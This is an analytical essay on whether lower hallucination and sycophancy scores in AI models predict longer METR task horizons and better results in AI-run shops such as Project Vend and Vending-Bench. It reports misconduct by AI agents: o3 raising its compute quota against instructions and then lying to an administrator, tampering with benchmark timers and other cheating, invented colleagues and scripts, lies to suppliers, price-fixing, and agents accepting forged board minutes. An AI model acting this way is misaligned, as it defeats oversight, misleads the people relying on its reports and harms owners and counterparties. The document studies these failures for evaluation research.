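Only two steps in this series have a hallucination score and a horizon for both models. From o1 to o3, hallucination got worse and the horizon got longer. From o3 to GPT-5, both improved. Two changes are far too few to establish a correlation, and the size of the second is uncertain. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives o3 a SimpleQA hallucination rate of 46%, 5 points below the figure in o3's own card, and OpenAI warns that it compares the latest versions of its older models. GPT-5's rate was 6 points lower than o3's. OpenAI's *Addendum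 to GPT-5 System Card* gives rates of 49% and 52% for two versions of GPT-5 from August and October 2025. With 4,000 questions, chance accounts for only about one point either way, so these shifts probably reflect changes to the models or to how OpenAI ran the test.

GPT-5 improved much more on other tests. In a sample of ChatGPT conversations with browsing on, the share of its factual claims containing an error was 65% lower than o3's. An AI grader judged the claims, and human checkers agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI thinks the grader was usually right when the two disagreed. So the hallucination rate fell by about an eighth or about two-thirds, depending on the test.

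OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses a different test again, based on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each reply. Suppose, for example, that one model makes 20 claims per reply and gets 5% of them wrong, while its successor makes 25 claims and gets 4% wrong. If errors are independent, about 64% of replies from each model contain at least one error. Similarly, if a new model makes fewer errors per step as an agent but takes more steps, it may finish no more tasks than the old one.

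### How far to trust the horizons

METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. If a skilled human needs time *t* for a task, the model's estimated chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* multiplied by (1/4) to the power 1/*β*. With *β* = 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with *β* = 0.6 only a tenth.

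METR changed its task suite in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. It also moved to different software for running the agents. o3's estimated horizon rose by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%, although neither model had changed. GPT-5's horizon therefore went from about 1.5 times o3's to 1.8 times. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the old suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contains both models' horizons.

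In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The software had penalised large values of *β*, which made every curve too shallow (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The January figures for o3 and GPT-5 predate this correction, but even if GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20%, it would be 171 minutes, still well above o3's 121.

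The uncertainty about each horizon is much larger than that. The 95% intervals on the new suite run from 74 to 201 minutes for o3 and from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty. Both models attempted the same tasks, so their ranking is probably more certain than the overlapping intervals suggest. The difficulty of the longest tasks is also uncertain, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others.

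The suite is running out of tasks that are hard enough for models released in 2026. None of its tasks takes a human more than 30 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of results, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. It also lists GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon. The estimate of over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol is far above the 16-hour limit, so the only usable figure for that model is 11.3 hours, which is calculated by counting all attempts that METR classed as cheating as failures.

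The 50% horizon is also a poor measure of reliability, because it can fall when a model becomes more reliable on short tasks. METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

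A 50% success rate is also a poor guide to how an agent will do when someone repeats a task. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Most of its failures at that length were therefore on tasks it failed every time, and a user who knew which tasks those were could avoid many of the failures.

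### Why an agent can do well with a poor memory for facts

PersonQA and SimpleQA test whether a model can recall a fact and whether it declines to answer when it can't, but an agent with tools can often look the fact up. OpenAI tested the effect of web access with FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people and checks each claim in them. Its charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* show that browsing cut o3's error rate by about three-quarters, from 24.2% to 5.7%, and GPT-5's from 3.7% to 1.0%. o3 also graded the answers and may have missed some of its own mistakes, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

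Comparing o3 with o4-mini, a small model released alongside it, is cleaner than comparing successive generations, because METR evaluated both models at the same time. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, o4-mini answered only 20% of questions correctly and 79% falsely, while o3 answered 49% correctly. But o4-mini's time horizon on software tasks was about an hour and a quarter, only a sixth shorter than o3's.

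METR's tasks may also make it unusually easy for agents to recover from invented facts. They are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. If an agent makes up the name of a function, the program crashes and the agent can try again. An invented payment account, like the one in Anthropic's shop, produces no error message. Rahman and colleagues found that agents recover less often from errors that stay hidden, so hallucination could matter more in a shop than it does on METR's tasks.

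How often a model declines to answer can change without any change in its knowledge. GPT-5-thinking-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, answered 22% of SimpleQA questions correctly, about the same as o4-mini's 24%. Its hallucination rate was 26%, compared with 75% for o4-mini, because it declined about half the questions. The full GPT-5 answered two and a half times as many questions correctly as GPT-5-thinking-mini but had a higher hallucination rate, so a ranking of agents by SimpleQA hallucination rate would put the smaller model first.

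AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, partly separates guessing from knowledge. Its hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly, essentially the formula applied to o1 and o3 above. When GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, it had the highest score on Artificial Analysis's index of general capability, but its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Zieminski quotes Artificial Analysis as finding that GPT-5.5 was more likely to answer when it lacked the knowledge.

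Two models are too few to show how hallucination relates to capability across the field, but this measure may be easier to separate from capability than the TruthfulQA scores that Ren and colleagues studied. Rankings also depend on what counts as hallucination. Vectara, another company that publishes a leaderboard, counts claims in a summary that are not in the source document. In May 2026, GPT-5.4-nano, a very small model, had one of the best results on that leaderboard, at 3.1%. Agents spend much of their time reading documents and tool results, so Vectara's test may be closer to their work than questions about birthdays and railway stations.

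### False reports about an agent's own work

An agent can also make false claims about what it has done or found, such as reporting that it ran a test when it did not. Web search does not help with these claims, because the relevant facts are in the agent's own record. The o3 and o4-mini system card includes an example from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The agent had 100 computing credits, too few for its task, and was told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500, and when an administrator asked about the unusual usage, it said it had stayed within the original limit.

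OpenAI measured false claims of this kind when it released GPT-5. It gave the models tasks they could not complete as asked and counted the responses that misrepresented what the model had done or what information it had.

| Situation | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle that the agent cannot remove | 47% | 17% |
| Web research with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Question about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% |

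These improvements are much larger than those on SimpleQA, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on similar situations, rewarding it for admitting that it could not do the task. Some of the gain may not carry over to different situations. Two other measurements suggest a smaller general improvement. An automated monitor that OpenAI ran on the models' reasoning in a representative set of ChatGPT conversations flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. In the 24 simulated environments of *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, GPT-5 acted deceptively about half as often as a comparison model. But GPT-5 showed in 14% of samples that it recognised a test of its alignment, and Apollo Research could not rule out that it behaves worse in real use.

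The trend after GPT-5 is less clear because the method changed. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took records of coding agents working inside the company, cut them off partway and had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each continue from the same point, with simulated tool results. GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to act as though existing work was its own and to ignore limits on what it could change, though nearly all of this was of low severity. Fabricated facts also seemed to become more common on ordinary ChatGPT prompts, although OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations created false alarms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports a further increase in coding agents going beyond what the user intended, again at low absolute rates. Agents' conduct in general therefore did not improve steadily after the large drop between o3 and GPT-5. These findings are not evidence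 that false reports are increasing, however, because going beyond instructions is a different fault from lying about the result.

### Whether the tests measured the wrong hallucination

The reduction claim could still hold if PersonQA measured the wrong kind of hallucination. Inventing a person's birthplace may have little to do with long tasks, whereas an agent that wrongly believes it has fixed a bug will build on the mistake. The step from o3 to GPT-5 fits this explanation, since false reports fell sharply and the horizon lengthened, but GPT-5 improved on so many things that its longer horizon could have other causes. The step from o1 to o3 offers slight support. Apollo Research found that o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1 on its tests of scheming, which means pursuing a goal by deceiving people, even though both hallucinated more on PersonQA. However, scheming is only loosely related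 to a model's honest mistakes about its own work.

A more serious problem is that METR's horizon largely ignores false reports at the end of a task. A failed attempt counts as a failure whether the agent admits it or claims success. OpenAI's tests, by contrast, use tasks that cannot succeed, so they show whether a model reports failure honestly but not whether honesty helps it finish anything. Training an agent to admit failure could be very valuable to a shop owner, who could then step in, but it could do this without lengthening the horizon at all. False claims should affect the horizon only when the agent makes them partway through and later steps rely on them, for example when it records in its notes that a faulty component works.

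The results on cheating also suggest that an agent can misrepresent its work often and still have a long horizon. In a METR task that required making code run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by altering the timer. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated horizon was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, which is still several times GPT-5's, and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. The size of that gap implies that cheating was common on the tasks that most affect the estimate. Cheating differs from sincerely holding a false belief about one's progress, so this is evidence against only one version of the reply.

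To test the rest of the reply, researchers would need to measure the false claims that agents make during long tasks within their ability, using the same harness for several model generations. If the reply is right, then among equally capable models, those that make fewer such claims will finish more tasks and succeed more consistently on repeated attempts. If false claims fell by half or more and neither result improved, that would be evidence against the reply, provided that the study was large enough to detect a useful effect. Supporters of the reply would also have to choose the benchmark before seeing the agent scores, because otherwise they could explain away any failed prediction by naming a new kind of hallucination.

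## Sycophancy scores and the shop that gave discounts

Sycophancy harmed the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office more visibly than hallucination did. Several generations of Claude have run the shop since 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, changed the agent's tools, instructions and colleagues as well as its model, so the experiment doesn't clearly show whether less sycophantic models make better shopkeepers.

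### The first phase

Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in 2025 under the name Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent's instructions were to make a profit. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and, without the agent knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

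The customers were Anthropic employees, and many of them tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances. But it handed out discount codes to people who argued for them and let others use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube.

The steepest loss came from metal cubes. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others followed, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. It then bought many of them and sold them for less than it had paid. According to AI Central's *AI Runs the Store*, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 over the month.

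The agent also passed up easy profits. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost $15 online. The agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. An agent whose only fault was sycophancy would probably have sold the first customer the drink and taken the second one's advice.

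Before the agent claimed to be human, it invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning, it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It recovered after writing notes about a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. According to the notes, it had learned at the meeting that the episode was an April Fool's joke.

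### New models, new tools and a manager

Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop in the second phase, when it expanded to New York and London. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on.

The agent now had software for tracking customers and orders, an inventory system that showed what it had paid for each item, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links for collecting money before ordering. Anthropic also told it to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened as a result, and Anthropic considers this instruction one of the most effective changes.

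Adding a second agent, Seymour Cash, was less successful. It acted as chief executive and was supposed to set targets and stop the giveaways. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers but approved about eight times as many.

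The fall in discounts is therefore weak evidence that the agents had become less sycophantic. Suppose the shop used to give 100 discounts of $1 and 10 refunds of $4, and now gives 20 discounts and 30 refunds of the same sizes. It has cut discounts by 80%, but discounts and refunds together still cost it $140. Anthropic suggests that the business may have started to make money despite its chief executive.

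Customers also found new weaknesses. One engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts in the United States. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, it accepted an employee's unsupported claim that a whole department had voted for one suggestion. It then announced that a human employee had won the job of chief executive.

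### The trial at the *Wall Street Journal*

In November 2025, a version of the shop opened in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* for a three-week trial. The first version of the agent ran on Sonnet 3.7 without a manager. According to Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, it kept to its rules while only a handful of colleagues could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. After more than 140 messages, one reporter convinced the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a temporary giveaway. When another reporter cited an invented company rule, the agent set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave both away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

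After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash, an AI chief executive. For a while the agents refused price cuts and special requests. Then the reporter behind the Soviet story produced forged documents, including minutes of a meeting where a board had supposedly suspended the chief executive's powers and stopped all sales for profit. The agents discussed the minutes, accepted them and made everything free again.

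Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that the context window might have filled up, making it easier for the agent to lose track of its goals. Logan Graham, who heads the team responsible at Anthropic, said the model also had fewer safeguards than the one Anthropic offers its users.

### Results from 2026

In a 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space, Andon Labs' founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, said the office shop was now running on the latest Sonnet model. Backlund said Claudius was less likely to quote prices that were too low. The interviewers described the business as profitable but gave no figures. Cash had taken over new projects, while Claudius handled daily requests. Their remaining failures included poor coordination. Cash once told Claudius not to buy an item, but Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until the order had gone through.

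By then, Andon Labs had moved on to larger businesses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). One was a shop in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, its agent, Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired staff but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. At a café in Stockholm, another agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

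These agents made their mistakes without anyone persuading them to. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* quotes Backlund as saying that Luna could do each task individually, such as buying stock or setting reasonable prices, but that making a profit might take something more strategic. This is close to the separate-property claim, but it is a conjecture with little evidence behind it. The store had taken in $2,000 at that point, and a new shop run by a person might also have started slowly.

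### Sorting the failures

The table gives the most obvious label for each of the main failures, together with other possible causes.

| Failure | Most obvious label | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Discount codes and free items | Sycophancy | Weak instructions |
| Discounts resumed after the agent had announced their end | Sycophancy | Lost context |
| Payments directed to an account that did not exist | Hallucination | Lost context, if the agent could no longer see the real details |
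| Metal cubes sold below cost | None of the three | Sycophancy; no display of purchase prices |
| $100 offer for Irn-Bru ignored | None of the three | Poor business judgement |
| "Sarah" and the claim to be human | Hallucination | Lost context; confusion about a partly deceptive set-up |
| Onion contract | None of the three | Ignorance of the law; sycophancy, since Cash praised the idea |
| Forged board minutes accepted | Sycophancy | Lost context; failure to check a document |
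| Eggs for a café without a stove | None of the three | Lost context, if the agent had known about the kitchen |

The forged minutes are a particularly doubtful case of sycophancy. In the usual benchmark, the model can give the right answer but abandons it to please the user. Claudius had no independent information about the board, so it had no right answer to abandon. It should have asked Andon Labs whether the documents were real, and its failure to do so may have been gullibility more than sycophancy. The two need different remedies, because an agent that readily refuses customers' requests could still act on a convincing forgery.

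A single response can also be both a hallucination and sycophantic. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines at several companies, run by agents on six models. A GPT-5 agent told an Andon Labs employee that it used a script to fill Amazon shopping carts. The script did not exist, but when the employee questioned the claim, the agent named the script and listed its inputs. Another agent, running on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, invented a pricing team when asked who made sure that prices were fair. When asked for the team members' names, it made up four, even though it had just written in its reasoning that it should not fabricate any.

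Andon Labs found that practically all the deception it observed involved inventing something to please a customer. A benchmark of factual recall would probably miss this, since the inventions were not failed attempts to recall a fact. Other false statements, such as wrong information about an order's status, sometimes occurred because the correct information no longer fit in the context window, and sometimes because the agent didn't check with a tool.

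### Why the shop cannot separate the model from its tools

To find out how much of the improvement came from the newer model, Anthropic would have needed to run both models with both sets of tools. The table below gives invented weekly profits for the four combinations.

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | −$50 | $10 |
| New model | −$40 | $60 |

The total gain is $110, but there is no single correct way to divide it between the model and the tools. The new model adds only $10 with the old tools but $50 with the new ones, because it makes better use of them. Someone who saw only the −$50 and the $60 could credit almost all of the gain to the tools, or nearly half of it to the model. Project Vend provides only the equivalents of those two figures, so its data would not contradict either view.

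The customers also changed, since Anthropic noticed that its employees had grown tired of pressing for deals. That would have reduced discounts even if the agent had stayed the same. At the *Journal*, the change in customers probably made discounts more likely, because the reporters had practiced on the first version for a week before they tried the second. Stern's trial also replaced the model and added a manager at the same time, so, as with the office shop, the effects of those two changes can't be separated.

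Some evidence suggests that instructions mattered. Anthropic says that better prompts reduced unwise discounts, and Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal could counteract a stream of exploitative requests. A newer model was not enough by itself. Claude Sonnet 4, a later model than the one used in the first phase, was running another of Andon Labs' machines when it sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. Andon Labs reports that the agent later cancelled orders from this promotion.

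A simulation can give every model the same customers. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the simulated counterpart of the shop, also averages five runs per model. But PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* quotes Petersson as saying models behave very differently in real life.

### How researchers measure sycophancy

The most common test counts how often a model changes a correct answer under pressure, as in the Canberra and Sydney example. To test for flattery, a researcher might show the model the same poem twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the praise. To test whether a model endorses a user's conduct, a researcher can describe something the user did wrong, such as reading a partner's private messages, and check whether the model's reply calls it wrong.

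These tests may rank models differently. A model that never gives up a correct mathematical answer might still praise every poem, because the quality of a poem is harder to verify. Scores on a single measure can also vary widely by subject. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which Willison quotes, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for advice. The criteria were whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Two benchmarks with different proportions of these topics could easily rank the same two models in opposite orders.

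Developers' own measurements suggest that sycophancy fell in 2025. Among the 2024 models that Ren and colleagues studied, the more capable ones were more sycophantic. But OpenAI's GPT-5 System Card reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5 and 0.040 for the thinking version (lower is better). When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it also reported that the model was less sycophantic than earlier Claude models. The two companies used different tests, so their results don't show whose models are less sycophantic.

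The shops improved less clearly over the same period. In August 2025, Andon Labs described all its agents as very sycophantic, and at least one of them was running on GPT-5. Two months after its release, Sonnet 4.5 gave away the *Journal*'s stock. These cases are evidence against the idea that an agent with a low sycophancy score can resist demanding customers. They are weaker evidence against the claim that sycophancy has fallen, because older models might have done worse in the same position. Graham told Stern that they would have done far worse.

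### From agreeing with a user to giving away money

Training chatbots to be helpful is a plausible cause of both sycophancy and discounts, because people tend to like agreement and favours. Anthropic and Andon Labs both blame this training for much of the agents' generosity. In the Latent Space interview, Petersson said the founders had wanted the agent to act like an entrepreneur and stock an item only if several people asked for it, but the early agent acted like an assistant and ordered whatever anyone requested. If sycophancy and discounts do share this cause, training a model to be less accommodating should reduce both.

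But the two situations differ in what the model has to weigh. In a benchmark question about a capital city, the correct answer is both accurate and helpful, and the only reason to give a different one is to please the user. In the shop, a discount does help the customer, but it harms the owner, who is usually absent from the conversation. To refuse, the agent has to put an instruction it received long ago ahead of the person now asking. A test of whether a model follows an employer's rules against a customer's wishes would resemble the shop much more closely than a test of opinions does.

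The first shop also suggests that an agent's willingness to refuse depends on the request. Claudius refused requests for dangerous goods but gave in to requests for lower prices. Developers train models heavily to refuse harmful requests, and in 2025 they had less reason to train them to refuse discounts. A general score for agreeableness would average over both kinds of request and might not predict how an agent responds to either.

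Benchmarks usually report a rate per question, but an agent running a shop faces the same kind of pressure again and again, so small rates add up, as errors per step do. If an agent gives way to 1% of attempts to make everything free, and 70 journalists each try once and independently, there is about an even chance that at least one succeeds. Halving the rate lowers that chance only to about 30%. An agent could therefore show almost no sycophancy on a benchmark and still have an even chance of giving away its whole stock. The actual attempts were not independent, because the reporters could see what had worked and build on it, so an agent's rate on a fixed list of questions probably understates the danger.

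### Sycophancy in long conversations

The suggestion that a full context window caused the collapse at the *Journal* has some support from research, but length seems to matter less than content. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, which has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) gave models up to 512,000 tokens of facts about an invented universe. Some questions contained a false premise, such as a wrong date, and the models went along with it in no more than 8.3% of cases at any length. In 5,760 attempts, they never invented an answer to a question about something missing from the text. Near the limits of their context windows, they instead became much more likely to decline to answer, doing so in up to 90% of cases.

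These models are newer than the ones in the first shop, and a false premise in a question puts much less pressure on a model than a reporter who argues for hours. The result doesn't rule out a link between long conversations and sycophancy, but it makes length alone an unlikely explanation. In another experiment in the study, the models had to follow many formatting and wording rules at once, and none ever followed them all when there were 80 or more. An agent that has accumulated dozens of policies could break one without any pressure from a customer.

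Two other studies, which Eliav summarises, examined conversations directly. Jain and colleagues (2026) found that models agreed more with the views of 38 real users as the record of earlier conversations grew. Prasad (2026) ran 80,433 trials on six models and found that a longer conversation reliably increased sycophancy only in the smaller ones. The content of the conversation had a much larger effect than its length, making models more or less sycophantic depending on whether the earlier exchanges were mostly agreement or correction.

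Prasad's result fits what happened between Claudius and Seymour Cash. Cash began as a strict manager, but Claudius kept describing customers who deserved an exception, and eventually the two agents agreed. Petersson's hypothesis is that as their context filled up with their own conversation, they went back to acting like the helpful assistants they were trained to be. At the *Journal*, the history was both long and full of people asking for free things, so we can't tell from the trial whether the length or the requests mattered. A test could separate the two by giving the agent an equally long history of routine orders before it saw the forged minutes.

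## Claude Opus 4.8: better component scores, a worse year in business

Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, was better at programming than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, but much worse at running a simulated business. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it outperformed Opus 4.7 on nearly all capability tests and on most measures of honesty. Yet at maximum reasoning effort, it ended a simulated year of running a vending machine with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Every model runs the same business in this simulation, Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, which was not true of the real shops.

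### Breakdowns in the first Vending-Bench

Backlund and Petersson designed the original simulation so that each task was easy and the only difficulty was keeping going over a long run. The agent used a search engine to look for products, emailed wholesalers, and told a second agent, which stood in for a human worker, to restock the machine. A language model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales from prices, weather and the season.

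The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But the model's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Most failures began when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the agent tried to restock that morning, before the goods arrived. When restocking failed, the agent got sidetracked. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as theft. In another, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of its tools instead of using them. A person would probably have checked the stock again a few hours later. The early restocking attempt did almost no harm by itself, and the damage came from the agents' failure to recover, which is the ability that the separate-property claim emphasises.

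Backlund and Petersson also checked whether breakdowns coincided with a full context window. Their agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of their history. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day this memory filled and the average day sales stopped was only 0.17. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling 86 days before its memory filled. They also tested GPT-4o mini with three memory sizes, and it did worse with more memory. They concluded that long input alone could not explain the breakdowns.

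The correlation is weak evidence, because with nine models its 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75. It also provides little evidence about whether forgetting causes agents to stop selling. Once the memory is full, the input stops growing, but the agent begins to lose its oldest messages. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point, as we would expect if they stopped because they had lost information. The better results with a smaller memory are also evidence against forgetting as the cause, but they come from a single weak model.

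### Vending-Bench 2 and its leaderboard

The second version is harder. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, some suppliers try to exploit the agent, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The agent again starts with $500, but it runs the business for a full simulated year. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Unsold stock no longer counts, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

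*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a secondary summary, adds that software shortens the agent's history when it reaches about 69,000 tokens and that the agent pays $100 for every million tokens it produces.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents each operate a vending machine and can email one another. The table below gives balances only for the single-agent benchmark, but its last column includes misconduct from both versions.

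| Model | Final balance | Reasoning effort | Misconduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 | not stated | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | not stated | lies to suppliers, withheld refunds, price-fixing |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937; $7,971 | Max; High | similar to Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992; $5,787 | Max; High | price-fixing only, and less often |
| Claude Fable 5 | below Opus 4.7 | every setting tested | lies to suppliers, price-fixing |
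| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | not stated | invented quotes, ignored refunds, broken agreements |

The first two balances come from Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and those for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 come from Anthropic. The balance for Fable 5, which Andon Labs tested in June, comes from its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives the Opus 5 balance and attributes it to the competitive version of the benchmark. TechFeed instead describes it as the average of five single-agent runs, which fits how Andon Labs reports the other balances.

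The balances rise from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, fall sharply with 4.8 and reach a new record with Opus 5. Comparing only Opus 4.6 with Opus 5 would suggest steady progress and leave out Opus 4.8, the generation most informative about the reduction claim.

### What improved in Opus 4.8

All the figures in the next table come from Anthropic. In SWE-bench Pro, a model must repair real software projects. In GraphWalks, a long-context test, it must follow links through a very large network, in inputs of up to 256,000 or a million tokens.

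| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 64.3 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 66.1 | 74.6 |
| GraphWalks, searching outwards from a node, 256,000 tokens | 76.9 | 85.9 |
| The same search, a million tokens | 40.3 | 68.1 |
| GraphWalks, finding a node's parents, 256,000 tokens | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| The same task, a million tokens | 56.6 | 83.3 |

Long-context scores rose a great deal, but the gain on hallucination depends on the measure. On four tests of factual recall without web access, including AA-Omniscience and a corrected version of SimpleQA, Opus 4.8 had the lowest share of wrong answers among six Claude models, mainly because it declined more questions. When Anthropic subtracted wrong answers from right ones, the two models compared here did not differ significantly on any of the four tests.

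Scores improved more on tests of a model's honesty about its own situation. In one, models were asked for the result of running code or reading a file when they had no tool for it, and Opus 4.8 was the least likely to make up a result. In another, Opus 4.8 summarised a coding session that had gone partly wrong, and it failed to mention the important problems in 3.7% of cases, far less often than Opus 4.7. When Anthropic asked what a deliberately misleading piece of code did, Opus 4.7 took a careless look and answered wrongly 25% of the time, while Opus 4.8 never did.

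For sycophancy, the closest match to the Canberra and Sydney test is a set of science and mathematics problems in which the user suggests a wrong answer and sometimes presses the model to accept it. Opus 4.8 reached the right answer more often than Opus 4.7. It was also less likely to contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. An automated audit measured seven ways of misleading users, including sycophancy, which it treated as excessive praise or endorsement of bad ideas. Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 as significantly better on most of the seven, without singling out sycophancy.

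All three component weaknesses seem to have shrunk or, on some hallucination measures, stayed the same, and general capability rose. A forecaster who accepted either the reduction claim or the simpler idea that new models improve at everything would have expected a higher balance. Anthropic warns that its diligence tests are short, simple exercises, and are therefore less predictive of the long sessions where lapses in diligence are most likely.

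### How the newer model lost money

*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of vending businesses, notes that a final balance shows little about why an agent did badly. Andon Labs therefore also read the records of the runs, and its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". If that run was one of the five behind the published average, the payment lowered the average by about $1,800, nearly a quarter of the gap between the two models at maximum effort.

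Opus 4.7 also bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. On a drink that sells for $3, for example, paying $2 instead of $1 halves the margin. Opus 4.8 also often left its machine mostly empty, so it had little to sell. In the Arena, it priced Coke far above its competitors and kept the price there after sales had stopped, reasoning that this was "premium positioning".

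It also managed its notes badly. Andon Labs counted about 100 rewrites of the same strategy document per run, along with a dozen overlapping notes, some with names that differed only in capitalisation. An agent that relies on its notes after its context is compacted could easily read an outdated one.

The model was less willing to accept a user's wrong answer, but it still fell for scams. As with the reporters' forged board minutes, the agent did not already know a right answer that it could stick to. It needed to look for other quotes or for evidence that the wholesaler delivers.

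### Reasoning effort and compaction

The result surprised Andon Labs, so it ran the models again at a lower reasoning-effort setting. Opus 4.8 did almost twice as well at High effort as at Max, while Opus 4.7 did better at Max. At Max, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 and had more than twice as many compactions. Andon Labs suggests that the extra reasoning filled the context window more often, so the agent forgot more.

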